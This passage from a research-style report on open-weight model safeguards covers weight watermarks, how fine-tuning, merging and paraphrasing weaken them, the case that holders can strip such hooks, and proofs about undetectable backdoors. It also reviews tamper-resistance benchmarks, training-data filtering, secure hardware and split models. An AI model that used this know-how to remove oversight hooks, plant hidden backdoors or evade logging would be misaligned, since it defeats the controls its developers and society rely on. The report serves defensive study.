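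For example, if L_anti is 2.0 now and would be 1.5 after the erasing step, the bracket is 0.5. If training reaches weights where the same step lowers L_anti only to 1.9, the bracket shrinks to 0.1. A user's fine-tuning that moves the weights a similar distance in that direction should then do less harm.

Xue and colleagues tested OpenMark on LLaMA-3-8B with full fine-tuning on mathematics. At a 5% false positive rate, OpenMark's detection rate was 70% after 300 steps and 37% after 1,500. The best earlier methods in the comparison reached 48% and 23%. After an even merge with the unmarked model, OpenMark's rate was 57%, compared with at most 34% for the others.

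The results look weaker at a false positive rate of 1%, where OpenMark caught 43% of texts after 300 steps, 17% after 1,500 and 28% after the merge. It still beat the earlier methods, but a developer who needed to keep false accusations rare would miss most of the model's text.

Training against the erasing change accounts for only part of the lead. After an even merge, an earlier method had an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training the model and detector together raised it to 0.82, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.87. The researchers' mathematical guarantee covers only small weight changes and applies to L_anti, not the detection rate. They accept that no watermark in the weights can survive unlimited modification, since a user can overwrite every weight.

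### Training through simulated merges

Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, enough to justify a defence specific to merging. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) introduces merge-adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep producing the watermark after someone mixes its weights with unwatermarked ones.

The method starts with two copies of the original model. One stays fixed, and the other is the student that will carry the watermark. Each training step has five parts:

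1. The fixed model predicts the next tokens in a sample of text, and the green-list rule boosts some of its predictions to create the target.
2. The program picks a random share α between 0.1 and 1.
3. It builds a temporary merged model, θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, from the student's weights θ and the fixed weights θ₀.
4. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the merged model's predictions.
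5. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce that divergence, and leaves the fixed model alone.

In ordinary distillation, α is always 1, so the student learns to produce the watermark only when its full weight change is applied. Here the target stays the same even when only a tenth of that change remains, so the student has to learn a change that produces the watermark across the whole range of α.

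In a trial on a model with about 1 billion weights, the detector caught 60% of texts after an even merge when α was chosen at random between 0.1 and 1, and 40% when α was fixed at 0.3. Fixing α also gave the text much higher perplexity, even before merging.

Scharff and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an assistant model, with a false positive rate of 1%. Before fine-tuning, the detection rate on English text was about 98% for both the new method and plain distillation. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of each watermarked model on German and another on mathematics, and merged the two copies in equal proportions.

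| Text from the merged model | Plain distillation | Merge-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 47% |
| German | 22% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 8% | 53% |

With the new method, the merged model was easier to detect on all three kinds of text than either of its fine-tuned parents. One likely reason is that averaging halves the changes from each parent's separate fine-tuning but keeps what both inherited from the same watermarked model. Across the SLERP merges, the method improved detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51.

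It also helped on a smaller Qwen model without any new tuning. After an even merge with the unmarked original, detection was 45%, compared with 27% for plain distillation. When only 30% of the merged weights came from the marked model, the gain was much smaller, from 9% to 14%.

The merging method also matters. TIES, which keeps the largest weight changes instead of averaging everything, preserved much of the watermark even without special training. After an even TIES merge of the Llama model with its unmarked original, the detector caught 80% of English texts when the model had been watermarked by plain distillation and 90% when it had been watermarked by the new method.

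Merge-adversarial training did little to protect the watermark from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, detection rates on English, German and mathematics were between 96% and 99%, both with plain distillation and with merge-adversarial training. Fine-tuning the models on German, mathematics or French reduced the rates to between 14% and 52% with plain distillation and between 17% and 54% with merge-adversarial training. Detection usually fell most on the subject used for fine-tuning.

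The watermark also makes the model worse before anyone merges it. Perplexity on English text rose from 3.8 for the unmarked model to 5.4 with plain distillation and 5.7 with merge-adversarial training. Accuracy on most knowledge and reasoning tests fell by at most about three percentage points. GaussMark, which the researchers didn't adapt to the new training, fell from 89% to 34% in an even merge with the unmarked Llama model.

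### Why the results don't form a ranking

Another method uses the structure of mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) trained a few secret experts to favour green tokens. The detector runs a suspect text through the developer's copy of the marked model to find where those experts would have acted, then checks the tokens that follow. After the marked model was fine-tuned for 1,000 steps, the detector still identified 60% to 66% of its texts at a 1% false positive rate.

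That is higher than OpenMark's 17% at the same false positive rate, but the two tests differ in almost every other respect.

| Test | Model | False positive rate | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 5% | 500 or 2,500 steps |
| Xue and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B | 5% and 1% | 300 to 1,500 steps |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | 1% | Alpaca, or up to 2,500 LoRA steps on web text |
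| Scharff and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1% | One or two passes through each subject's data |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts models | 1% | 1,000 steps |

In the ETH Zurich tests, 2,500 steps on general text covered about 41 million tokens, while the same number of steps covered about 60 million in Bakshi and colleagues' test. GaussMark's 68% after an even merge in the ETH Zurich tests and its 34% in Scharff and colleagues' tests also come from different models and different false positive rates, so the gap doesn't mean that the method became less durable.

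Comparisons within one set of tests are more reliable, though the developers of a new method usually run them. A developer choosing a watermark would need to test the candidates on its own model, at the same false positive rate, after the same modifications, and on the kinds of text users will ask for.

### Rewriting the output

People can rephrase a model's output or translate it into another language and back. No change to the weights can prevent this, although some watermarks survive rewriting better than others.

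A green list that depends on the previous token is vulnerable to editing because changing one token affects two pairs of neighbouring tokens. If an editor replaces 30% of the tokens at random, about 49% of the pairs stay intact. In the earlier example of a 200-token text with 80 green tokens, z would fall from 4.9 to about 2.4, barely above the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

OpenStamp's meaning-based green lists survived paraphrasing better. After another language model paraphrased text from Llama 2 7B, Bakshi and colleagues' detector still caught 91% of it at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 60% for the distilled green list and 55% for GaussMark. In Xue and colleagues' tests with a different paraphraser, OpenMark's detection rate fell from 92% to 32% after one rewrite and to 17% after three.

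Detection depends heavily on how much the text is rewritten. Zhao and colleagues used a paraphrasing model at two strengths on text from Llama 2 7B. After light paraphrasing, the detection rate was 84% for MarkTune and 24% for the distilled green list. After heavy paraphrasing, the rates were 27% and 3%. Translating the text into French and back gave rates of 83% and 32%.

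## Why a holder can remove a hook, and how far training can resist

Fine-tuning and merging weaken watermarks even when nobody is trying to erase them. Someone who wants a hook gone can choose which changes to make and keep making them. The argument that such a person will succeed has five steps:

1. A model's output depends only on its weights, the inference program and what the program feeds in, and the holder controls all of these.
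2. If the hook is a separate part, such as a logger or a guard model, the holder can run the model without it.
3. If the hook is in the weights, the holder can train it away, because the model's useful abilities don't depend on it.
4. One person who succeeds can publish the result for everyone else.
5. The hook affects only the model that carries it, so a holder can also switch to a model without one.

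Most of this holds up well, though some of the steps have exceptions that a developer might use.

### Control of the weights and the program

The calculation that produces a piece of text has four inputs:

output = f(θ, P, x, r)

Here θ stands for the weights, P for the inference program, x for the prompt and r for the random numbers the program uses to pick tokens. On a private machine, the holder sets all four. The developer can't influence the result after the download unless it keeps some of the weights or an essential step on a machine the holder can't open.

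Loggers and guard models belong to P, so the holder can leave them out.

A developer could try to make the model depend on the guard model by training it to answer only when the prompt contains a secret code, which the guard model adds after checking the request. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains why a secret in the input gives no protection against someone who has the complete system. Everything the model reads passes through that person's machine, so they can read the code and then supply it without the check.

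### Hooks inside the weights

A holder cannot simply leave out a trained flag or a watermark, because it is spread over many weights. But developers design these hooks not to affect the rest of the model's behaviour. The training for flag tokens, for example, penalises any change on harmless text. The better a developer does this, the less the model's other abilities, such as French or mathematics, depend on the hook, and the less a holder loses by training it away.

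Developers usually add such a hook to a model that is otherwise finished. Just before that step, the weights had nearly the same abilities and no hook. The holder may not have those earlier weights, but knows that they exist and that they probably differ only slightly from the published ones.

One theorem seems to offer a way to prevent further training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a developer can rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network gives the same outputs as the original, is similar in size and has one more layer.

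The method builds redundancy into the weights, much like an error-correcting code. For example, if a network stored the number 2 three times and always used the middle value, changing one copy to 2.1 would still give 2. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of slightly changing that weight alone. Here such a change never has an effect, so training leaves the weights as they are.

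The theorem covers only gradient descent. A change to many weights at once, such as a merge, could still alter the output. A network frozen this way also couldn't learn a new language or a company's legal documents, which would remove one of the main reasons to download an open-weight model. Developers need a model that keeps its hook but can still learn everything else, which is much harder to build.

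### Sharing a modified copy

A hook that stops almost everyone can still fail if one person publishes a copy without it. If each of N people has a probability p of removing the hook and sharing the result, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has more than 3 million downloads a month. If 3 million people had a model, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being able and willing to remove its hook and publish the result, the chance of at least one public copy without the hook would be about 95%. That chance would be zero if nobody could remove the hook. To prevent such a copy, the hook therefore has to withstand the most capable person who wants to remove it, not just the typical user.

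Very large models have some protection from their size. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But such a group can publish its modified copy, or run it online for people who lack the hardware. The hook would then work only for people who still used the developer's version.

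### Switching to another model

Even a hook that nobody could remove would cover just one model and its descendants, so its value depends on what else people can download. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that from tools already available. If a new model can do nothing that older ones can't, its marginal risk is small, and a hook on it would prevent little harm because someone who wanted to avoid the hook could use an older model.

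A hook is more useful on a model that is well ahead of the alternatives, because anyone who switches models to avoid the hook has to accept a weaker one. That lasts only until another developer publishes a comparable model without a hook. If every developer agreed to add hooks, people could keep using older models without them, although these would fall further behind each year. Developers rarely know how much capability a misuser would lose by switching because, as Tse and colleagues note, most evaluations don't systematically compare a new model with existing tools.

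### What a secret key adds

The best reply to the removal argument is that a holder can't always tell whether removal worked. They can see whether a flag token still appears, but can't test for a watermark without the secret detection key. After modifying a watermarked model, the holder doesn't know whether the detector would now identify 60% of its texts or 6%. They can accept the risk of detection, or keep changing the model and perhaps damage its writing.

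A weak watermark can also expose someone who writes a lot. Suppose a typical text has a z-score of only 0.5, far too low to identify it as watermarked. If investigators can link 100 texts of similar length to the same source, the combined z-score is about 0.5 × √100, or 5. Someone who tested only a few texts with a borrowed detector might wrongly conclude that the mark was gone.

Developers keep the key secret but usually not the method. Researchers publish how their watermarks work and how well each one survives common changes, so a holder without the key can estimate the effect of a change but can't measure it. Hooks might be harder to remove if developers could also hide whether the weights contain one. Cryptographers have studied a closely related problem.

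### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control a model's output through a small change to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and then sell customers a tiny change to their applications, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval. A developer could use the same mathematics to hide a hook.

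"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines two levels of secrecy. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the key can find it by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no such algorithm can find it even with all the weights. Only white-box undetectability would protect a hook in an open-weight model.

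Their first construction works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the owner of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The developer treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature, and adds a signature checker beside the classifier. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the answer instead of the classifier. People without the key can't make new signed inputs, even after seeing some.

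This backdoor is only black-box undetectable, meaning that it can't feasibly be detected by querying the model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the weights, so a holder might find it and remove it.

A white-box version works for a much simpler kind of model, with one hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and x. The training program sets gᵢ and bᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output weights wᵢ.

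A cosine changes sign when its angle shifts by half a turn. The developer chooses numbers that look random but share a secret direction, so that adding the key to any input shifts every angle by about half a turn. Every cosine changes sign, and so does the answer. Telling these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving the problems behind some modern encryption. However, the backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

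The researchers built a similar backdoor for another type of network with one hidden layer. Both backdoors leave the training data and method unchanged and alter only the random numbers.

### Later proofs and the models they cover

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to more complex networks using obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program while preserving what it computes. The paper also adapts the idea to language models using steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that this obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use, and that even the scheme's honest models must contain obfuscated circuits.

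Their own result covers networks with many layers, under three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers, which shortens it from n numbers to m, and training never changes this layer.
- The remaining layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the differences between their inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

The developer's key is a list of numbers, z. Adding z to any input barely changes the output, while nobody else can efficiently find even one pair of different inputs with such similar outputs. The developer's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). The difference between the backdoored models and honest ones is about √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors, so when n is much larger than m, nobody can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

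Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use for this key, which is to prove who trained a model. The developer would reveal z, and anyone could then check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of zeros. The proof works only once because it reveals z, although other cryptographic methods could make it reusable. It identifies a model that investigators already have, but doesn't mark or record the text the model writes.

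| Proof | Models covered | Who can't detect the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, with signatures | Any classifier | Someone who can only try inputs |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, with random features | Two types of network with one hidden layer | Someone with the weights |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Obfuscated networks and language models | Someone with the weights |
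| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two other constraints | Someone with the weights and unlimited computing power |

None of these white-box proofs covers an ordinary open-weight language model, because developers train such a model's first layer along with the rest and publish the weights without obfuscation.

### What a hidden hook would need

The theory also fits backdoors better than it fits hooks. A backdoor reacts to an input prepared by someone with the key, but a hook for harmful text has to react when the user doesn't have the key and would rather not trigger it. The developer therefore has to teach the model a general condition, such as "this text helps someone build a weapon", usually with labelled examples.

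Kaneko proves that a yes-or-no condition taught in this way can't have the secrecy of encryption. If a training method can teach the condition to a model from 10,000 labelled examples, anyone with 10,000 similar examples can use the same method to train a model that recognises it. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, the developer can't teach it to the original model either.

Kaneko tested this on four assistant models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one version, the hidden condition depended on a single secret position in the input. As the model learned to react to it, a second model trained on labelled examples learned to recognise it too. In another version, recovering the condition required solving a problem used in cryptography, and neither model did better than chance.

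The theorem assumes that the person trying to uncover the condition has suitable labelled examples, which the weights alone don't supply. It also doesn't apply to secrets that a developer writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers used for training. Finally, it concerns working out the condition, which a holder may not need to do to remove the hook.

A developer who wanted a hook to be undetectable would also have to keep it secret. A proof that the hook can't be detected doesn't help once a holder has read about it on the download page. But a secret hook would make the developer harder to trust, because users couldn't tell a hidden safeguard from a hidden means of control.

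### Removal without detection

A person can remove something without being able to find it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They adapt self-correction, an older idea from computer science.

Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30 reliably, you pick a random number, such as 7. You ask the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then ask it to add the results, 27 and 23. If all three answers are right, the total is 50. Each answer has at most a 15% chance of being wrong, so the total is right at least 55% of the time. You repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common total, without ever learning which inputs the program gets wrong.

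The same trick can defeat a backdoor that affects only certain inputs, because the model receives random questions instead of the one its maker prepared for. The method doesn't need access to the weights. But the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues cover only tasks whose correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, one close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They don't extend to a request for an essay, which has no obvious equivalent of splitting a sum into random parts and adding up the answers.

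The result therefore gives no method for language models, but it shows that a hook can be undetectable and still removable. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a watermark without the key. In one case, 500 steps on general text cut the detection rate from 99% to 35%.

### Training against simulated tampering

Developers can also expect tampering and train a model to withstand it. OpenMark does this for watermarks by simulating a change that would erase the mark. Researchers have used the same idea more widely to protect refusals. In each round, the training program makes a temporary copy of the model, tampers with the copy, and measures how harmful it has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same tampering would do less damage. A simple version of the loss is:

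L = L_useful(θ) + λ × average of L_safe(a(θ)) over simulated attacks a

L_useful measures how well the model does its normal work, and a(θ) stands for the weights after attack a. L_safe is low if the tampered model still refuses harmful requests, and λ sets how much L_safe counts relative to L_useful. To protect a flag token, a developer could replace L_safe with a term that is low if the tampered model still reliably raises the flag.

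The average includes only the attacks that the developer simulated. A real attack might run for longer, use different data or change the weights in another way. Casper and colleagues note that each existing method trains against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that a wider variety might help.

Their 2026 review also found that defences perform much worse in independent tests than their inventors report. Inventors often report that a model withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when separate teams test the defences, the best last only about several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Many methods fail within dozens of steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published in August 2025, dozens of training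 examples could undo the methods then in use within minutes.

Some developers instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to obscure the knowledge without erasing it. In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back.

Several hundred fine-tuning steps aren't much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work burdensome.

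### TamperBench

In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues compared defences under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model. Some imitated harmless fine-tuning, others trained the model on harmful material, and one altered its internal values as it ran. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result.

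They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. They also tested each modified model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and excluded any that lost more than 10% of its original score. Without this rule, an attack might have counted as successful even if it left the model complying with every request but unable to give useful answers.

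All 21 models were vulnerable to at least one kind of tampering, with worst-case scores above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One Mistral assistant had already scored 0.64 before tampering, so tampering didn't account for all of this. Smaller tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 or higher, so size alone didn't protect them.

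TAR, a method that trains against simulated fine-tuning, produced the best result among the five hardened models, lowering the Llama model's worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any tampering, the hardened model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Part of that loss came from answers that didn't follow the required format, but most came from wrong answers.

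Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves and got similar results. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, yet after malicious tampering these models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmful answers.

Defences did better when the researchers limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. Once they had tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it reduced one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama base model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength fine-tuning, all the tuned defences still allowed scores of at least 0.82. Training of this kind may therefore protect a safeguard from small or accidental changes, but not from somebody determined to remove it.

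These tests measured refusals, not hooks. A flag token is also a trained behaviour, and a holder can easily see when it is gone, so it would probably be just as hard to protect. A watermark with a secret key is different because the person tampering with it can't tell whether the tampering worked.

### Deep Ignorance

A developer can avoid some of these problems by never giving the model the dangerous ability. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) by removing material on dangerous biology from a model's training data.

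They filtered the data in up to two stages. A fast program first looked for words from a list that another language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed this check and were not reviewed further. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, between 8% and 9% of all documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

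The researchers then trained several base models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data and the others on filtered versions. To avoid handling dangerous information, they tested the models on harmless facts related to biological threats.

The standard test for this was easy to game, because always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options together, and compared the probability it assigned to each answer.

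On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no visible loss of general knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned them on scientific text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. The researchers report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training.

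Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when the text concerns a dangerous subject. The same fine-tuning made no difference to the models trained on filtered data, because the articles didn't contain the facts that had been filtered out.

The protection failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about a text they had never seen. A model with a search tool could find such texts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could search for the same texts directly, so the model may add less in these cases, though it could still help someone who found a paper but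 couldn't understand it.

Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the summaries, so filtering and circuit breaking worked well together. But no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the summary attached. The team also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data. This gave no clear benefit and often improved the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false documents taught them the vocabulary.

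### How much the filtering result proves

The researchers attacked their own models, and they accept that a better attack might recover more. Defences have often looked weaker once other teams tested them. The models were also small and text-only, with much less training than competitive models of the same size. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They also cite a test in which one form of filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

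O'Brien and colleagues discuss whether resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is enough. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training data may be harder to get. The collection of harmless biology documents and test questions that the researchers used cost its creators more than $200,000, and building a dangerous one would take rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

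Filtering also seems to work only for certain harms. Models trained without toxic text don't consistently resist tampering better than other models, and can be more vulnerable to some harmful prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the type of harm matters because precise scientific facts come from few documents, while a model can become rude or obey a harmful request without any special knowledge. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent harassment or scams.

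### Why missing knowledge lasts longer than a hook

To remove a hook, a person only has to stop the model from doing something. The abilities they want are already in the weights, and training on ordinary text is often enough to remove the hook. Restoring missing knowledge is harder, because someone has to find that knowledge, put it into a usable form and teach it to the model. Ordinary text won't supply a laboratory technique that it doesn't describe. The UK AI Security Institute rates curating training data and giving outside auditors full access to a model as the two most important ways to manage the risks of open-weight models.

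Filtering also removes useful biology along with the dangerous kind, so a medical researcher who needs the missing facts has to add them back. A hook leaves the model's knowledge intact for everyone.

Leaving knowledge out of a model doesn't help anyone trace harmful text. A filtered model doesn't log what people ask, flag dangerous requests, or mark its answers. If somebody used one to write thousands of threatening letters, investigators would find nothing in the letters to connect them with that model.

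## Tying the model to secure hardware or a remote server

A developer can force users to accept a hook by withholding something the model needs to run, such as a decryption key or some of its layers. Users can then run the model without the hook only if they can recover the missing part.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. The design guide *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains that even the operating system can't access this area's memory, and that the hardware disables debugging tools inside it. A developer could therefore let customers run a model on their own premises without revealing the weights to them.

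The protected area can also prove which program it is running, a process known as attestation. The hardware computes a measurement, a short code derived from the program's files that changes if anyone edits them. It then signs the measurement with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. A developer could use this to make a log compulsory:

1. The developer writes an inference program with a built-in log and notes its measurement. It then encrypts the weights and publishes them.
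2. The holder downloads the encrypted weights and starts the program in the protected area of their own machine.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and sends it to a key server.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved one. If they match, it sends the decryption key over a channel that only the protected area can read.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and generates text.
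6. The program encrypts its record of the prompts and responses so that only the developer can read it, then sends it off.

If the holder deletes the logging code, the measurement changes, the key server withholds the key, and the weights stay unreadable.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar system for companies that run another firm's model on their own machines, but there the customer decides what to log and how long to keep the logs. *Amulet* (2025) adapts the idea to personal devices. Its protected area decrypts the weights and disguises them, so the unprotected part of the device can do the main calculation without exposing them.

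The developer could log everything, or only the texts that a guard model flags. Attestation can also reassure users by letting them check that they are running a program whose logging rules they have seen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting the people who supply data confirm that the program doesn't keep it. The same hardware can therefore enforce logging or prevent it, depending on which program the parties approve.

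NVIDIA notes that whoever operates the machine can still shut the program down or block its connection. For logging to stay compulsory, the model would have to stop running whenever the connection failed.

Secure hardware now slows language models by only a few percent. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion weights produced text about 1.5% more slowly on four processors and about 3% more slowly on eight. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a slowdown of 4% to 8% on the previous generation of NVIDIA chips.

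The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between chips, including every command sent to the graphics processor, while the calculations hardly slow down. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a simulated model that sent about 181 commands per step took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. Bundling the commands reduced that to 1.04 times. Software that doesn't bundle commands can lose 30% to 40% of its speed.

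Asad and Grunseid measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to a chip may still recover readable weights from its memory. NVIDIA's design doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels, which are indirect clues such as the timing of a calculation. These gaps matter more on a holder's own machine than in a guarded data centre, because the holder has physical access and may want the weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that the hardware protects only the place where the model runs, so it can't control a working copy that gets out. After a single theft, anyone could download an ordinary copy of the model without the log.

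Until that happens, this is not an open-weight release, because although anyone can download the file, nobody outside the protected area can read or change the weights.

### Hardware locking

A cheaper approach ties the model to a type of chip without using a protected area. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of lock, mostly on small image models.

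A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. Some chips have special circuits for pruned models, in which many weights are zero, or for particular number formats. The developer fine-tunes the model to work well in one form and badly in another:

L = L(p₁) + λ(ε − L(p₂))²

L(p₁) is the model's ordinary loss in its approved form, where a share p₁ of its weights is zero. L(p₂) is its loss in the unapproved form, and the squared term pushes that loss towards a high value, ε. λ controls how much this term counts. In one test, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76% in its approved form to about 1%, no better than guessing, when a quarter of its weights were zero.

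A chip without the required circuits can imitate them in software, though this made a language model with 2.7 billion weights run about half as fast. Further training also restored most of the accuracy of some locked models after about five passes through the data.

A hard lock encrypts the weights with a key derived from the chip. One kind of key comes from the number of clock cycles the chip takes to do a series of additions. This key has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and trying them all on a small model would take between 4 and 33 days of processor time. Another kind comes from the random state of the chip's memory when it powers up. This key has more than 256 bits, far too many to guess.

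Neither kind of lock slows the model on approved hardware once it has loaded, but neither would keep a hook in place. Clifford and colleagues did not design the locks to resist people who have approved hardware, and they state that none of the locks provides security on its own. Someone with approved hardware could still run the model with a program that keeps no log. The developer would control only which machines ran the model well, and would learn nothing about how people used it.

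Locking a model to approved hardware also excludes people who can't afford the chip, and a driver update or an ageing component might stop the model from running for people who own one. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful for safety only in niche applications.

### Split models

A developer can instead publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on a server. The holder's machine does part of the calculation for each token, sends the intermediate values to the server and waits for the result. The added delay is:

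delay = n × k × r

Round trips add a total delay of n × k × r, where n is the number of tokens, k is the number of round trips per token and r is the time for one round trip. With one 50-millisecond round trip per token, a 500-token answer takes an extra 25 seconds. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, the round trips would delay the answer by more than eight minutes.

The amount of data is less of a problem than the delay. A model that sends 4,096 two-byte numbers per token transfers about 8 kilobytes each time, or 4 megabytes over a 500-token answer. A fully hosted model has all its layers in one place, so the user waits for only one round trip before the text starts to arrive. Casper and colleagues suggest research into methods that send fewer messages. If each trip could cover five tokens, the extra 25 seconds would fall to five seconds.

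The layers a developer keeps on its server determine what it can log. If the server has the last layers, it computes the scores for the next token and can choose that token. It can then record the whole response, add a watermark or stop a harmful answer. If the server has only middle layers, it receives internal values and would need a probe or similar tool to judge what the text is about. Most research on split models has other goals, such as running large models on small devices or hiding users' inputs from the developer, and hiding inputs would make logging harder.

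The main risk is that somebody reconstructs the missing layers. The holder can see what goes to the server and what comes back, and could use these exchanges to train a substitute. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, but researchers don't yet understand how the difficulty grows with the model's size or the share that is hidden. Keeping more layers on the server makes reconstruction harder but leaves less for the holder to run. The holder can study and change only the published layers, so a split model isn't an open-weight release.

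### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If Enc encrypts a number and Dec decrypts it, the scheme provides special forms of addition and multiplication, ⊕ and ⊗, such that:

Dec(Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b)) = a + b

Dec(Enc(a) ⊗ Enc(b)) = a × b

CKKS, the usual encryption scheme for language models, gives approximate results. It handles addition and multiplication but not functions such as the exponential in softmax, so programmers replace those with polynomials. An encrypted value can also be multiplied only a limited number of times before the program has to refresh it, which is slow.

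A developer could publish encrypted weights and keep the only decryption key. Anyone holding the weights would run the model and send the encrypted output to the developer, who could read it, log it or refuse to decrypt it. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which only the developer can encrypt inputs for the model, so the developer would see the prompts instead.

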